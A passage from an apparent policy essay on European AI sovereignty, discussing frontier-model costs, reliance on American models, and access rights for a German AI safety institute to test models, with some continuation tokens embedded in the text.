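Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most countries can keep up with the frontier. They write that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, these models would cost between 8 and 43 times as much at the end of a three-year project as at the start. They think it is more realistic for countries to run models on their own infrastructure and control how their institutions use them.

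A good European model would make Europe less dependent on American models, even if it were somewhat behind them. Hospitals and banks could keep working if the US government cut off access to American models again. Developing a European model would also train people who could later join a safety institute.

But European companies would probably still buy American models, and criminals could use any model they could get. So DE-AISI would still need access to Claude and GPT. It could study a European model in depth without asking Washington, but that would not show whether Anthropic's newest safeguards worked.

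A shared European model would also have one or more home governments. If its developer were based in Paris, the French government might be able to keep German testers out unless the partners had agreed on access rights when they founded the project. Germany would then have to decide with its partners whether American testers could examine the model before release.
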